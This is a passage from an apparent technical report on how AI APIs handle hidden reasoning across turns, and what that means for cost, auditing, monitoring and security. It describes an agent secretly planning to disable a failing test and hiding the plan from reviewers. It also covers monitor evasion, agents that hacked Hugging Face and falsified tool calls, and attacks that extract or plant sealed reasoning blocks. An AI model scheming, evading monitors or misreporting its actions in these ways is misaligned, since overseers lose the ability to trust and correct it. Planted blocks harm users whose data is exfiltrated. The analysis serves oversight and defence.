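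Developers can check this for their own applications, since each response from OpenAI includes the number of tokens read from and written to the cache.

### The Claude Code change

In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally dropped earlier reasoning in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code usually sends the full reasoning history so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains what went wrong.

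On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code resumed sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The cache had expired by then, so the next request would be slow and expensive in any case. Anthropic decided to clear the older reasoning from that request only, then go back to sending the full history. This makes sense given the arithmetic above, because old reasoning costs the most to read once the cache has expired, and there is no cached prefix left to break.

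A bug made Claude Code repeat the clearing of earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Each request set the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using tools, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions.

Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because removing more reasoning with each request led to repeated cache misses.

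The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic fixed it on April 10 in version 2.1.101. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the problem, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle and partly because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. They took more than a week to find the cause. On April 23, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers.

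The developer Simon Willison (2026) picked out this bug from the three problems that Anthropic described, and noted that the models themselves did not cause the problems. The other two problems make it hard to use the complaints to measure this bug's effect. Claude Code also ran at a lower default reasoning effort from March 4 to April 7, and from April 16 to April 20 it had an instruction to write less, which hurt its coding. The clearing bug was in effect without either of the other problems for only a few days in April.

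Anthropic published no before-and-after score for the bug, but its account is evidence that losing reasoning can do noticeable harm in real work, particularly during tool use. It is weaker evidence about ordinary dropping, which keeps the current turn's reasoning. The bug also combined the disadvantages of both designs, since the model lost its reasoning and users lost the cache. For old tool results, Anthropic advises developers to clear enough at once to justify breaking the cache, and the same advice would suit old reasoning.

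## What each design does to oversight and auditing

To explain why a model acted as it did, an investigator needs to know what was in the model's context. Part of that context is hidden reasoning, which only the provider of a closed model can read. Even an API that drops earlier reasoning keeps the reasoning from the current user turn in context, so an outside investigator is always missing some of it. If the API carries sealed reasoning forward, the investigator is also missing the reasoning from all earlier turns.

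### Who can read what

An outside auditor here means a regulator or research group that works for neither the developer nor the provider.

| Reader | Reasoning dropped | Carried forward, sealed | Carried forward, readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The answers, and a summary if the application shows one | The same | The same, and the reasoning if the application shows it |
| Developer | The visible record and any summary | The visible record, any summary, and blocks that only the provider can open | The visible record and all the reasoning |
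| Outside auditor | What the developer hands over, and the reasoning only if a copy exists and the provider opens it | The same | The full log, if the developer hands it over |
| Provider | The reasoning as the model writes it, and later only if a copy exists | The reasoning as the model writes it, and again whenever a request includes it | The same, if the provider runs the model |
| **Does the developer's readable log include everything the model reads from earlier user turns?** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

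The "dropped" column describes a closed model. Someone who runs gpt-oss can save the reasoning before dropping it, and can still read it when the model no longer can.

### Dropped reasoning may still exist

Dropping earlier reasoning changes what the model reads, but an auditor can't infer from this whether a copy still exists. If OpenAI stores the history, for example, it still has GPT-5.5's old reasoning after the model can no longer read it. In a stateless conversation, the only lasting copy may be the sealed block on the developer's server.

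Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not keep the reasoning, but the customer may have an encrypted copy that only OpenAI can decrypt. To read it, an auditor would need the customer to have saved the encrypted blocks and OpenAI to agree to decrypt them. That would take a special arrangement, because neither OpenAI's API nor Anthropic's returns raw reasoning.

Dropping earlier reasoning also makes it more likely that nobody has a copy of it. The developer has little practical reason to save text the model will ignore, and may delete it to keep a database small. When the model reads its old reasoning at every turn, the developer has to save that reasoning for the application to work as intended.

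A provider can monitor reasoning without storing it. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of the model that involves tools. A live monitor like this can flag a problem while a request is running, but it only looks for problems that someone anticipated. An investigator with a new question a month later needs a stored copy of the reasoning.

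### Whether dropping forces plans into the open

The safety argument for dropping earlier reasoning is that any lasting plan then has to pass through a record other people can inspect. This matters most to developers and auditors, who can't read sealed reasoning. The provider gains less because it can read the reasoning under either design.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program's failing tests. In its hidden reasoning, the agent decides to disable the last test if it can't fix it. It fixes the others and answers, "One test still fails. I'll look at the test settings next." The user replies, "Go ahead." If the API keeps earlier reasoning, the agent now reads its decision to disable the test, but if the API drops that reasoning, the agent reads only the remark about the settings.

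A reviewer would see that remark as an ordinary progress report, but it may be enough to lead the agent back to its plan. The agent can then carry the plan through the record without reviewers recognising it, just as readers couldn't infer the model's motive from a list that didn't include Einstein.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests indicating that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing any reasoning. Subtler misconduct is harder to tell from an honest mistake. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does poor work on AI safety research. The poor results alone can't show whether the model was unwilling or unable to do better. Dropping earlier reasoning therefore offers the least protection against plans that reviewers would struggle to spot anyway.

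The agent could also write the plan in a file or in its notes. Dropping earlier reasoning does help in this case, because the plan is then in text a reviewer can open instead of in sealed text. But after a turn with forty tool calls, the reviewer may have a lot of files to check.

Nor does dropping stop the agent from forming the plan again when it sees the failing test. But this does give the provider's monitor another chance to catch it. Suppose a monitor notices a plan 60% of the time when the agent writes it out. If the agent has to write it out twice, the chance of noticing it at least once is

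1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%.

This assumes the two chances are independent, which is optimistic, since a monitor that misses a euphemism once will probably miss it again. If the agent can still read its earlier reasoning, it may write only "now do what I decided" before switching off the test, and a monitor that reads just the newest reasoning will learn very little.

Dropping is therefore a modest precaution, and nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers catch plans under each design.

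### One line of reasoning for the provider, a gap for the developer

Carrying reasoning forward lets the provider's monitor follow a plan from the first turn to the action it leads to. Each request includes the earlier reasoning, so this can work even for a customer with Zero Data Retention.

A monitor can misjudge an action when it doesn't see the whole conversation. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results together. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read only the inputs and reasoning had to judge whether Astra had the user's consent for an action. It made some mistakes because the user gave approval in a later turn that the monitor couldn't see.

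However, the provider could drop old reasoning from the model's input and still keep a copy for the monitor. Carrying the reasoning forward adds certainty that the earlier plan was in the model's input when it acted.

Keeping earlier reasoning may make the newest reasoning less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote much less on ARC-AGI-3 when its earlier reasoning was kept and compaction was used. In OpenAI's monitoring tests, monitors generally did better when the model wrote more reasoning. If a model writes less because it can read its old plan, the monitor needs to read that plan too.

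By turn 20 of the earlier cost example, the model's input contained 76,000 tokens of old reasoning. With sealed blocks, the developer can't read any of it. If the model deletes a customer's file on that turn, the log contains the request and the deletion, but not the old reasoning that may have led to it. If old reasoning is dropped instead, the log is missing only the reasoning from turn 20 itself.

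The developer can still replay the conversation by sending the same blocks back, but a replay has several limits on recent Claude models:

- **The result can vary.** Many of these models reject any change to the settings that control how randomly they choose each token. The developer can run the request fifty times and count how often the model deletes the file, but can't make it repeat its original choices.
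- **The blocks may not work for an auditor.** Blocks from Claude Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and some other models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. Anthropic's API drops other accounts' blocks without an error, so an auditor could unknowingly replay the conversation without its earlier reasoning.
- **Nobody outside Anthropic can change one message and keep the reasoning that followed.** To find out whether a particular email caused the deletion, an auditor would want to remove the email and run everything else again. On models that check whether a block belongs to its conversation, the later reasoning would fail that check.

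Developers can test whether the earlier reasoning affected what the model did by running the final turn with and without it. If the model deletes a file in 40 of 50 runs with its earlier reasoning and in 5 of 50 without it, the reasoning probably contributed. The developer still won't know which part of the reasoning contributed, or whether the cause was a misunderstanding or something worse.

### What a reasoning summary leaves out

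Both companies offer reasoning summaries, which can help a developer notice that a model has misread a request. But the summaries are a poor substitute for the original reasoning, partly because the model's input includes that reasoning and never the summary.

Anthropic says summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but gives no figures for how often they omit something important. Which ideas are key also depends on the reader's question. A summary of a long debugging session could reasonably leave out one sentence about switching off a test, even though that might be the only sentence an auditor is looking for.

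An example in OpenAI's guide shows how hard it is to check a reasoning summary. A user asks for the capital of France, and the summary mentions the idea of adding "a hint of that charm" Paris is known for, but the answer is only "The capital of France is Paris." A reader can't tell whether the model considered the addition and rejected it or the summariser exaggerated a passing thought.

Developers may also design summaries to leave out the worst material. In its advice on gpt-oss, OpenAI says its own products use a summariser that "reviews and blocks harmful content" before users see it. This is sensible for a chat window, but if a model's reasoning includes a plan to do harm, the summariser may remove the passage an investigator most needs.

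Many logs contain no summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI returns one only on request and may require the customer to verify its organisation first. Anthropic's newer models also omit it by default. Anthropic's summaries have also become less detailed at the start. On Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines were fuller than the rest, whereas Claude Mythos Preview summarises from the first token.

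### How far stated reasoning reflects what drives an answer

Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Access to unfaithful reasoning is less useful for oversight. A common test of faithfulness adds a misleading hint to an exam question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model then chooses B because of the hint, faithful reasoning should mention it.

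Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test in 2025 on reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Later papers summarise their result differently. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) says reasoning models admitted relying on hints less than 20% of the time, whereas *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gives rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. By either account, the reasoning often left out a hint that had affected the answer.

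Young's study is especially relevant to dropping earlier reasoning because it compared the reasoning with the final answer. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with one of six kinds of misleading hint. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to. Young then checked whether the reasoning and the answer contained words connected with the hint.

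| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would find no mention of the hint in 67% of these cases, compared with 12% for someone who also read the reasoning. When an API drops the reasoning and nobody keeps a copy, most of this evidence is gone.

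The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Young searched for words such as "professor" and "leaked", which misses paraphrases and can also count unrelated uses of words like "source" or "pattern" in thousands of tokens of reasoning. Some models would have chosen the same wrong option without any hint. Still, the difference between reasoning and answers is large.

The share of cases where only the reasoning mentioned the hint also varied widely between models. It was 93.0% for gpt-oss-120b, none of whose 819 answers mentioned the hint, and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Among the kinds of hint, the share was highest, at 72.2%, when the hint was a previous answer. Multi-turn conversations contain many previous answers, so a model may often follow one without telling the user.

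*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, though far from perfect. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which internal reasoning may have been more faithful than visible output, which fits Young's results.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. On other tasks, a model may keep writing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. This favours keeping records of long, difficult tasks, where the model probably needed its reasoning. The reasoning may be a poorer guide to easy decisions, even though some of them have serious consequences.

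An auditor can't use a correct answer as a sign of faithful reasoning either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between correctness and faithfulness across models and datasets. But the final step from reasoning to answer was less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer, with a rank correlation between 0.33 and 0.80 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). This is a problem for auditing because the decisions people later want explained are often close ones.

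### Asking the model for its reasons later

An auditor without a readable log would naturally ask the model why it acted. If the API has dropped the reasoning, the model has to infer its motive from the visible record, just as the auditor would.

In the example of the failing test, the user might ask why the agent switched it off. The model could reply that the test was unreliable, and nothing in the visible record would contradict this even if the model's real reason was to finish the task sooner. A detailed and confident explanation wouldn't be better evidence, because the model could write one whichever reason it had.

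If the API carries the reasoning forward, a model asked to explain an earlier answer can refer to what it wrote, so its explanation has a better basis. But in Young's experiment, the models' reasoning often mentioned the hint, while most of the answers they wrote right after it did not. Nobody had asked the models to explain their answers, so a direct question might get them to mention the hint more often. With sealed blocks, the person asking still couldn't compare the reply with the reasoning.

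With several Claude models, Anthropic's API may also return a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction" if someone tries to get the model's internal reasoning into the answer. Anthropic tells developers to read the thinking blocks instead, which contain at most a summary of that reasoning.

A model's later explanation of its actions can help auditors decide what to look for in files, messages and test results, but on its own it shows little about why the model acted.

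### The drop in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model did, and why, from its reasoning or its actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

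OpenAI gave Astra a range of tasks and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done. In some tests, OpenAI added something to the task that could influence the result, and the monitor had to tell whether it did. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps Astra took or a property of its output, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor read Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both.

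The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths when it was given only the reasoning, and it generally did worse when it was given everything. It did better on Astra when it was given only the actions, partly because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. OpenAI attributes some of that improvement to peculiarities of the tests.

Most of the decline comes from Astra's shorter and less informative reasoning. Astra sometimes wrote almost no reasoning, and the gap between the models narrowed when they reasoned for longer. In a test with health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Even a complete log of readable reasoning would mislead an auditor here.

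Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If reasoning is most faithful when the model needs it, this makes more tasks hard to monitor.

In separate tests, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, mostly when instructed to. Lower monitorability gives people less evidence about how the model behaves, but it doesn't mean that the model behaves worse, since OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning, and is investigating alternatives such as monitoring the model's internal activity.

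OpenAI didn't compare dropping earlier reasoning with carrying it forward in these tests. But the results weaken the oversight argument for carrying it forward, because a continuous line of reasoning is less useful to a monitor when the reasoning is short and leaves things out. The results don't make the visible record a good replacement for the reasoning, since monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those limited to actions.

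### The case for readable reasoning

If the developer receives the reasoning as plain text, the log contains what the model read, and an auditor can examine it without asking the provider. The auditor can also edit a sentence of the reasoning and rerun the next turn, which is the most direct way to test whether that sentence affected the response. Young's comparison was possible only because the 12 models had readable reasoning.

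Providers of closed models have a commercial reason not to publish the reasoning, because competitors could train on it. Sealing the reasoning reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, since even traces that Zhang and colleagues reconstructed from answers were useful for training. A provider could give auditors access under contract without publishing the text to every customer.

Readable reasoning can also expose private information. OpenAI warns that the raw reasoning of gpt-oss may reveal the developer's instructions to users. It could also contain guesses about a user's health or finances that the answer leaves out. These risks are a good reason to hide raw reasoning from users, but a weaker reason to withhold it from developers and auditors. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss can include a summary for the user alongside the full text for the developer.

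The most serious safety objection to letting customers read the reasoning is that it could change what the model writes. If customers complain about reasoning that looks careless or hostile, the provider will be tempted to train the model to write something nicer. The model could then learn to write reassuring reasoning without changing its behaviour. Sealing the reasoning reduces that pressure.

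This objection is about training, however, and a provider can let people read the reasoning without training on their reactions. A provider can also create the same pressure on sealed reasoning by grading it internally. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet monitorability still fell, so hiding reasoning from readers evidently isn't enough to keep it informative.

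If auditing were the only concern, readable reasoning would be the best of the three arrangements. Limiting access to developers and auditors would keep most of the benefit with less risk of copying and exposure, but the provider would have to agree to give them access.

### The records in the Hugging Face investigation

An investigation in summer 2026 illustrates such access. During a test of hacking skills in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises.

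The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw reasoning. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. They also had about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

Hugging Face's own records could show that someone had broken in and taken data, but the agents' reasoning and messages helped the investigators establish why. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim. The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Both points would have been hard to establish from the tool calls alone.

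The visible record was also less reliable than the safety argument for dropping earlier reasoning assumes. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents did not seem to try to alter their reasoning, so in this incident it was a useful check on the record of their actions.

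Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, and individual actions had no timestamps. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents made errors and may have described the attackers too charitably. The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't replay its decisions.

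Each agent in this test was working on a single assigned task, so even the older rule would have let it keep its reasoning between tool calls. The test therefore doesn't compare dropping reasoning with carrying it forward. The investigation depended on stored transcripts, which OpenAI had because it was running the test itself. If a customer with Zero Data Retention had been running the agents, the investigators might have found only encrypted blocks on the customer's servers, or nothing.

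Readers of the published report see less evidence than the investigators did. OpenAI was allowed to remove any non-public information from it, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Some quotations from the agents' reasoning are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where noted, but readers cannot check this.

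According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigations like this to go further and establish how an agent's reasoning evolved during an incident, and whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so someone would have to keep the reasoning at least that long.

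## What each design does to security and privacy

Reasoning kept for investigators can also be stolen. With stateless requests, developers store the reasoning on their own servers in sealed blocks, and some publish those blocks in their logs without knowing what they contain. In 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could recover the contents.

### What the encryption has to protect

When reasoning passes through the developer, the provider has to keep it secret, prevent changes to it, and make sure it is used only in the conversation that produced it. Authenticated encryption, the usual method, meets the first two requirements. The provider encrypts the text with a secret key and adds a tag, a short code computed from the key and the encrypted text. If someone changes even one character of the encrypted text, the tag no longer matches and the provider rejects the text.

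Sealing a reasoning block doesn't tie it to its conversation. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a test database and confirms the request. The agent writes in its hidden reasoning, "The user has confirmed the deletion, so I can go ahead." Someone then copies the sealed block into another conversation, where the agent is working on a live customer database and nobody has confirmed a deletion. The provider accepts the block because nobody has read or altered it. The model then reads the block as its own earlier reasoning, including the statement that the user has confirmed the deletion.

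Moving an encrypted reasoning block can also reveal its contents, even if nobody breaks the encryption. The provider decrypts the block for the model, so a person who can't decrypt it may still be able to get a model to repeat the text.

A provider can close this gap by computing the tag from the earlier conversation as well:

tag = MAC(key, encrypted reasoning, hash(earlier conversation))

MAC stands for message authentication code, the function that computes the tag. The hash is a short fingerprint of the earlier conversation that changes if any character does, so the tag won't match in a different conversation. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) recommends a design like this after showing what can go wrong without it.

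### Reusing blocks outside their conversation

The cryptographer Matthew Green spent a weekend testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs and reported the results in May 2026 in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Any change to an encrypted reasoning block produced an error, but an unaltered block still worked in a different session and even in a different account. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one account, and the number then appeared in a new session on another account where nobody had mentioned it.

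Most of the reused blocks had no visible effect. When Green told a model to think about some data without revealing it, the model mostly did not reveal it, even after he moved the blocks to new sessions. He inferred that each company probably protected all its customers' reasoning with a single key. Anyone who obtained that key could read the blocks in any customer's logs, which matters for customers with Zero Data Retention. If each customer had a separate key, a stolen key would expose only that customer's reasoning.

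Green reported his results to both companies. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them, and Anthropic said it saw no security implications but might add a warning to its documentation. Green still advised both to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts.

By July, Panfilov and colleagues had shown that the problem was more serious. They recovered hidden reasoning from blocks issued by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by having less protected models from the same company repeat it. They couldn't compare the recovered text with the originals, which only the providers have. But on 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text was usually close to the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. This is good evidence that the models were repeating real reasoning, though it doesn't show that every word was right.

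Recovered reasoning is useful to anyone who wants to copy a model, because it can be much better training data than reconstructions like those of Zhang and colleagues.

Hidden reasoning can also include harmful information that the model leaves out of its answer. In an example from Panfilov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, but its reasoning discussed how thieves steal particular cars. Training models to avoid such reasoning could make their reasoning less informative to monitors, so keeping it secret is partly a safety measure.

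A sealed block can also carry instructions into someone else's work. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an ordinary script for editing a presentation, but a planted block led it to add code that uploaded the file to an outsider's server. The readable conversation contained no such instruction. People who continue a published agent session are especially exposed because they load blocks someone else supplied.

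### Private data in published logs

Panfilov and colleagues also collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face. They recovered 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, from the 315,320 sealed blocks in those sessions. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything sensitive, but 328 sessions (4.9%) had at least one such block. An AI model labelled the items, so some may be misclassified.

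Some of the personal information was harmless because it came from benchmark sessions, which often include an invented person's passport and payment details. But real users' sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

Most of the sensitive information in the reasoning blocks also appeared elsewhere in the same log. In a broader count covering three categories, the researchers found 704 sensitive items in the hidden reasoning from real users' sessions. Only 64 of them, about 9%, did not appear in the visible chat.

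A careful user could have missed those 64 items, because searching the readable text would not have found them. Some may have come from a memory feature that gave the model information from outside the conversation. Others may have stayed in the reasoning after the user removed them from the messages.

Asking an agent to remove private details from the log before publication can make the problem worse. The model may list those details in its hidden reasoning to work out what to remove, and the cleaned log then contains a new, encrypted copy of them.

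Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend deleting all sealed blocks before publishing a log that involved private information. They expect private logs to contain far more sensitive data than public ones. This is plausible, but they tested no private logs.

### What the providers had fixed by publication

The researchers told the three companies about the attacks before publishing. By August 2026, the researchers could no longer carry out the attacks. They credit changes the companies made but don't describe those changes.

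The checks on earlier messages that Anthropic and OpenAI now document probably aren't the explanation, because they came later. Anthropic's checks start with accounts created on or after August 31, and OpenAI's start with GPT-6.2. Both companies also restrict passing reasoning from a stronger model to a weaker one, which would block these attacks more directly. In July, GPT-5.6 models could read reasoning from GPT-5 and o4-mini, but OpenAI now says reasoning can't pass between model families. If both statements are accurate, OpenAI has tightened this rule too.

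Google doesn't appear to have announced any change. The only evidence of one is that the attacks stopped working on Gemini.

The fixes don't remove the underlying weakness. A model has to read its old reasoning to use it, so there is always some chance that a user will get the model to repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues warn users never to treat sealed blocks as confidential storage.

### How Anthropic ties a block to its conversation

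Anthropic calls its new rule "preserved thinking". When a developer sends back a sealed block, Anthropic's API compares the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message with those the model had when it produced the block. If they match, and the current model is allowed to read the block, the reasoning goes into the model's input. In the database example, the copied block would fail this check because the earlier messages are different.

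If they don't match, the API rejects the whole request and identifies the first block that failed. The developer can instead choose a setting that drops that block and every reasoning block after it and lets the request continue. The response then lists the dropped blocks.

The comparison is strict about content, but developers can still add messages at the end or change settings such as the maximum answer length. Images are compared by their contents, so a link to "the latest screenshot" will cause a mismatch when the picture changes. Each reasoning block also records the one before it, so developers can remove the oldest blocks but can't leave gaps.

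Comparing the messages doesn't protect a complete leaked log, because the messages in it still match. On four models, Anthropic therefore lets only the account that created a block, or a linked account, use it. Accounts in the same organisation on Anthropic's platform, Amazon's cloud or Google's cloud are linked automatically. Anthropic says this protects private information in leaked logs and makes it harder for banned users to keep copying from a new account.

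The table shows which models and accounts the rules covered as of December 2026.

| Claude models | Accounts whose earlier messages must match | Only the creating account or a linked one can use a block |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Created on or after August 31, 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Created on or after August 31, 2026 | Not listed |

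Anthropic's earlier documentation exempts older accounts only on Fable 5.1 and says that later models will apply the check to everyone. The newer support article, which the table follows, exempts them on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 too. Anthropic says it began with new accounts because it sees the most copying there. That is a sensible place to start, but the check doesn't stop copying from older accounts on those models.

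### An agent that rewrites its system prompt

Suppose a coding agent's program rebuilds the system prompt for every request and includes the current time in it. The agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2, and its developer has set the API to drop blocks that fail the check. The user sends two messages, and the model calls one tool after each.

| Request | What arrives | Time in the system prompt | Blocks the program sends back | Blocks the model reads |
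|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First user message | 10:00 | None | None |
| 2 | Tool result | 10:01 | A | None |
| 3 | Second user message | 10:05 | A, B | None |
| 4 | Tool result | 10:06 | A, B, C | None |

The model wrote block A when the time in the system prompt was 10:00. At request 2 the time is 10:01, so A fails. Every later block fails the same way at the next request, so the model never reads its earlier reasoning. With the default setting, request 2 would return an error instead.

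If the user asked for a plan to move a database, block A might contain the steps and the reasons for rejecting two other plans. At request 2, the model can read its tool call and the result, but not its reasons for making the call. This is worse than the old practice of dropping reasoning between user turns, which would have kept A at request 2 and C at request 4.

Anthropic advises developers to leave the system prompt unchanged and append a new system message when something changes. The program would keep the 10:00 prompt and add "The time is now 10:05" at the end of the conversation. The new message has the same authority as the system prompt. Because everything before it stays the same, all the blocks remain valid, and at request 4 the model reads A, B and C. During tool use, the new message must come after the tool's result.

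Earlier time messages will pile up, and deleting them would edit the conversation. Anthropic has a trial version of system messages that expire when the next user message or tool result arrives. The program keeps sending the expired messages, but the model no longer reads them and Anthropic doesn't charge for them.

### OpenAI's advice to keep the prefix unchanged

OpenAI has a similar rule for GPT-6.2 and later models. *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to "keep the prefix unchanged", because the API drops reasoning if they edit the earlier conversation. It warns that without that reasoning, answers can get worse and the model may use more tokens to repeat earlier work. OpenAI describes removing reasoning items as one of its safeguards against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

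OpenAI tells developers to append new messages instead of rewriting old ones, and to put details that change, such as the time, in later messages. Developers can also add tools or change the reasoning effort by appending an item.

GPT-6.2 also makes the agent with the changing clock easier to fix. The API now places the top-level instructions after the conversation, so changing them shouldn't affect earlier reasoning. But OpenAI charges the full input price for those instructions with every request.

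OpenAI drops the affected reasoning without returning an error, whereas Anthropic rejects the request by default. A faulty program can keep running on OpenAI's API while the model works without its earlier reasoning, and the developer will notice only by checking the response's list of removed items. However, OpenAI's check still passes if a whole message is deleted, which would invalidate later blocks on Claude.

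OpenAI can also separate users who share one developer's account. A developer can attach a "safety_identifier" to each request that identifies the user. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI drops reasoning created under a different identifier, so one customer of an application can't reuse another's reasoning. But if the developer sends no identifiers, every request passes this check.

### What developers give up

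Anthropic acknowledges that developers have many honest reasons to edit earlier messages. For example, a user may ask an application to erase a phone number from an old message. If the developer overwrites the number, the reasoning that followed fails the check on both companies' newest models. The model loses useful reasoning, but this may be right, because that reasoning could repeat the number.

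If the developer using GPT-6.2 deletes the whole message instead, the later reasoning can remain valid, so the phone number may survive in a sealed block where the developer can't see it. Deleting all the later blocks as well would be safer.

Developers who compact conversations themselves have to change their programs more. A common method summarises the oldest turns and keeps the recent ones word for word. The model wrote the reasoning in those recent turns while the full history was still in place, so on Claude those reasoning blocks now fail. The developer can remove them or condense the whole session into one message. Anthropic says condensing everything works about as well as more elaborate methods for most workloads, but gives no figures.

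Alternatively, developers can let Anthropic's API do the compaction, which doesn't count as an edit, and keep some control over the summary by supplying their own instructions. They lose more if their program cuts individual turns out of the middle of a conversation, because every later block then fails. Anthropic's context editing can remove old tool results without this problem.

Developers also have less freedom to move a task to another model or account once it has started. A cheaper model may not be able to read a stronger model's plan, and a company can lose reasoning when it switches between unlinked accounts. On models with the account rule, researchers in different organisations can't fully continue each other's published sessions, but the rule also protects them from blocks that someone else has planted.

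These drawbacks are small for a new application that only adds messages, which also keeps its prompt cache intact. They will mostly affect existing programs that rewrite their history. Providers get much of the benefit because their models become harder to copy, although Anthropic argues that copied models also endanger the public because they can gain capabilities without the safeguards. The account rule does more for customers, because it protects them if a log leaks.

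### Whether dropping is safer

Dropping reasoning from earlier user turns limits what the model can reuse later. The model can't follow an instruction that someone planted in that reasoning, or repeat a password that appears only there.

A provider that drops old reasoning still issues sealed blocks, because the model needs its reasoning between tool calls and a stateless program has to receive the blocks and send them back. The blocks can stay in the developer's log long after the model has stopped using them. One published log contained API keys in the hidden reasoning of GPT-5.2 Codex. In a developer's test, the closely related GPT-5.2 had no option to carry reasoning forward, so dropping old reasoning evidently doesn't keep secrets out of logs.

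Dropping earlier reasoning does not by itself prevent someone from reusing a reasoning block in the current user turn, where the API still has to accept reasoning. The block therefore needs to be tied to its conversation.

Dropping earlier reasoning makes it easier to delete, because the next user turn doesn't need it. Early deletion is a privacy advantage in conversations about health or money, though it would leave an investigator with less evidence.

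The table compares the main arrangements, assuming that the provider keeps no other copies and the developer doesn't delete the blocks.

| Arrangement | Reasoning in the developer's logs | Reasoning stored at the provider | Where the model can use it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped, with sealed blocks | Yes, encrypted | No | The current user turn |
| Carried forward in sealed blocks without conversation checks | Yes, encrypted | No | Any conversation with a compatible model |
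| Carried forward in sealed blocks with conversation checks | Yes, encrypted | No | The same conversation |
| Carried forward from the provider's storage | No | Yes | Conversations linked to the stored history |
| Deleted after every response | No | No | Nowhere |

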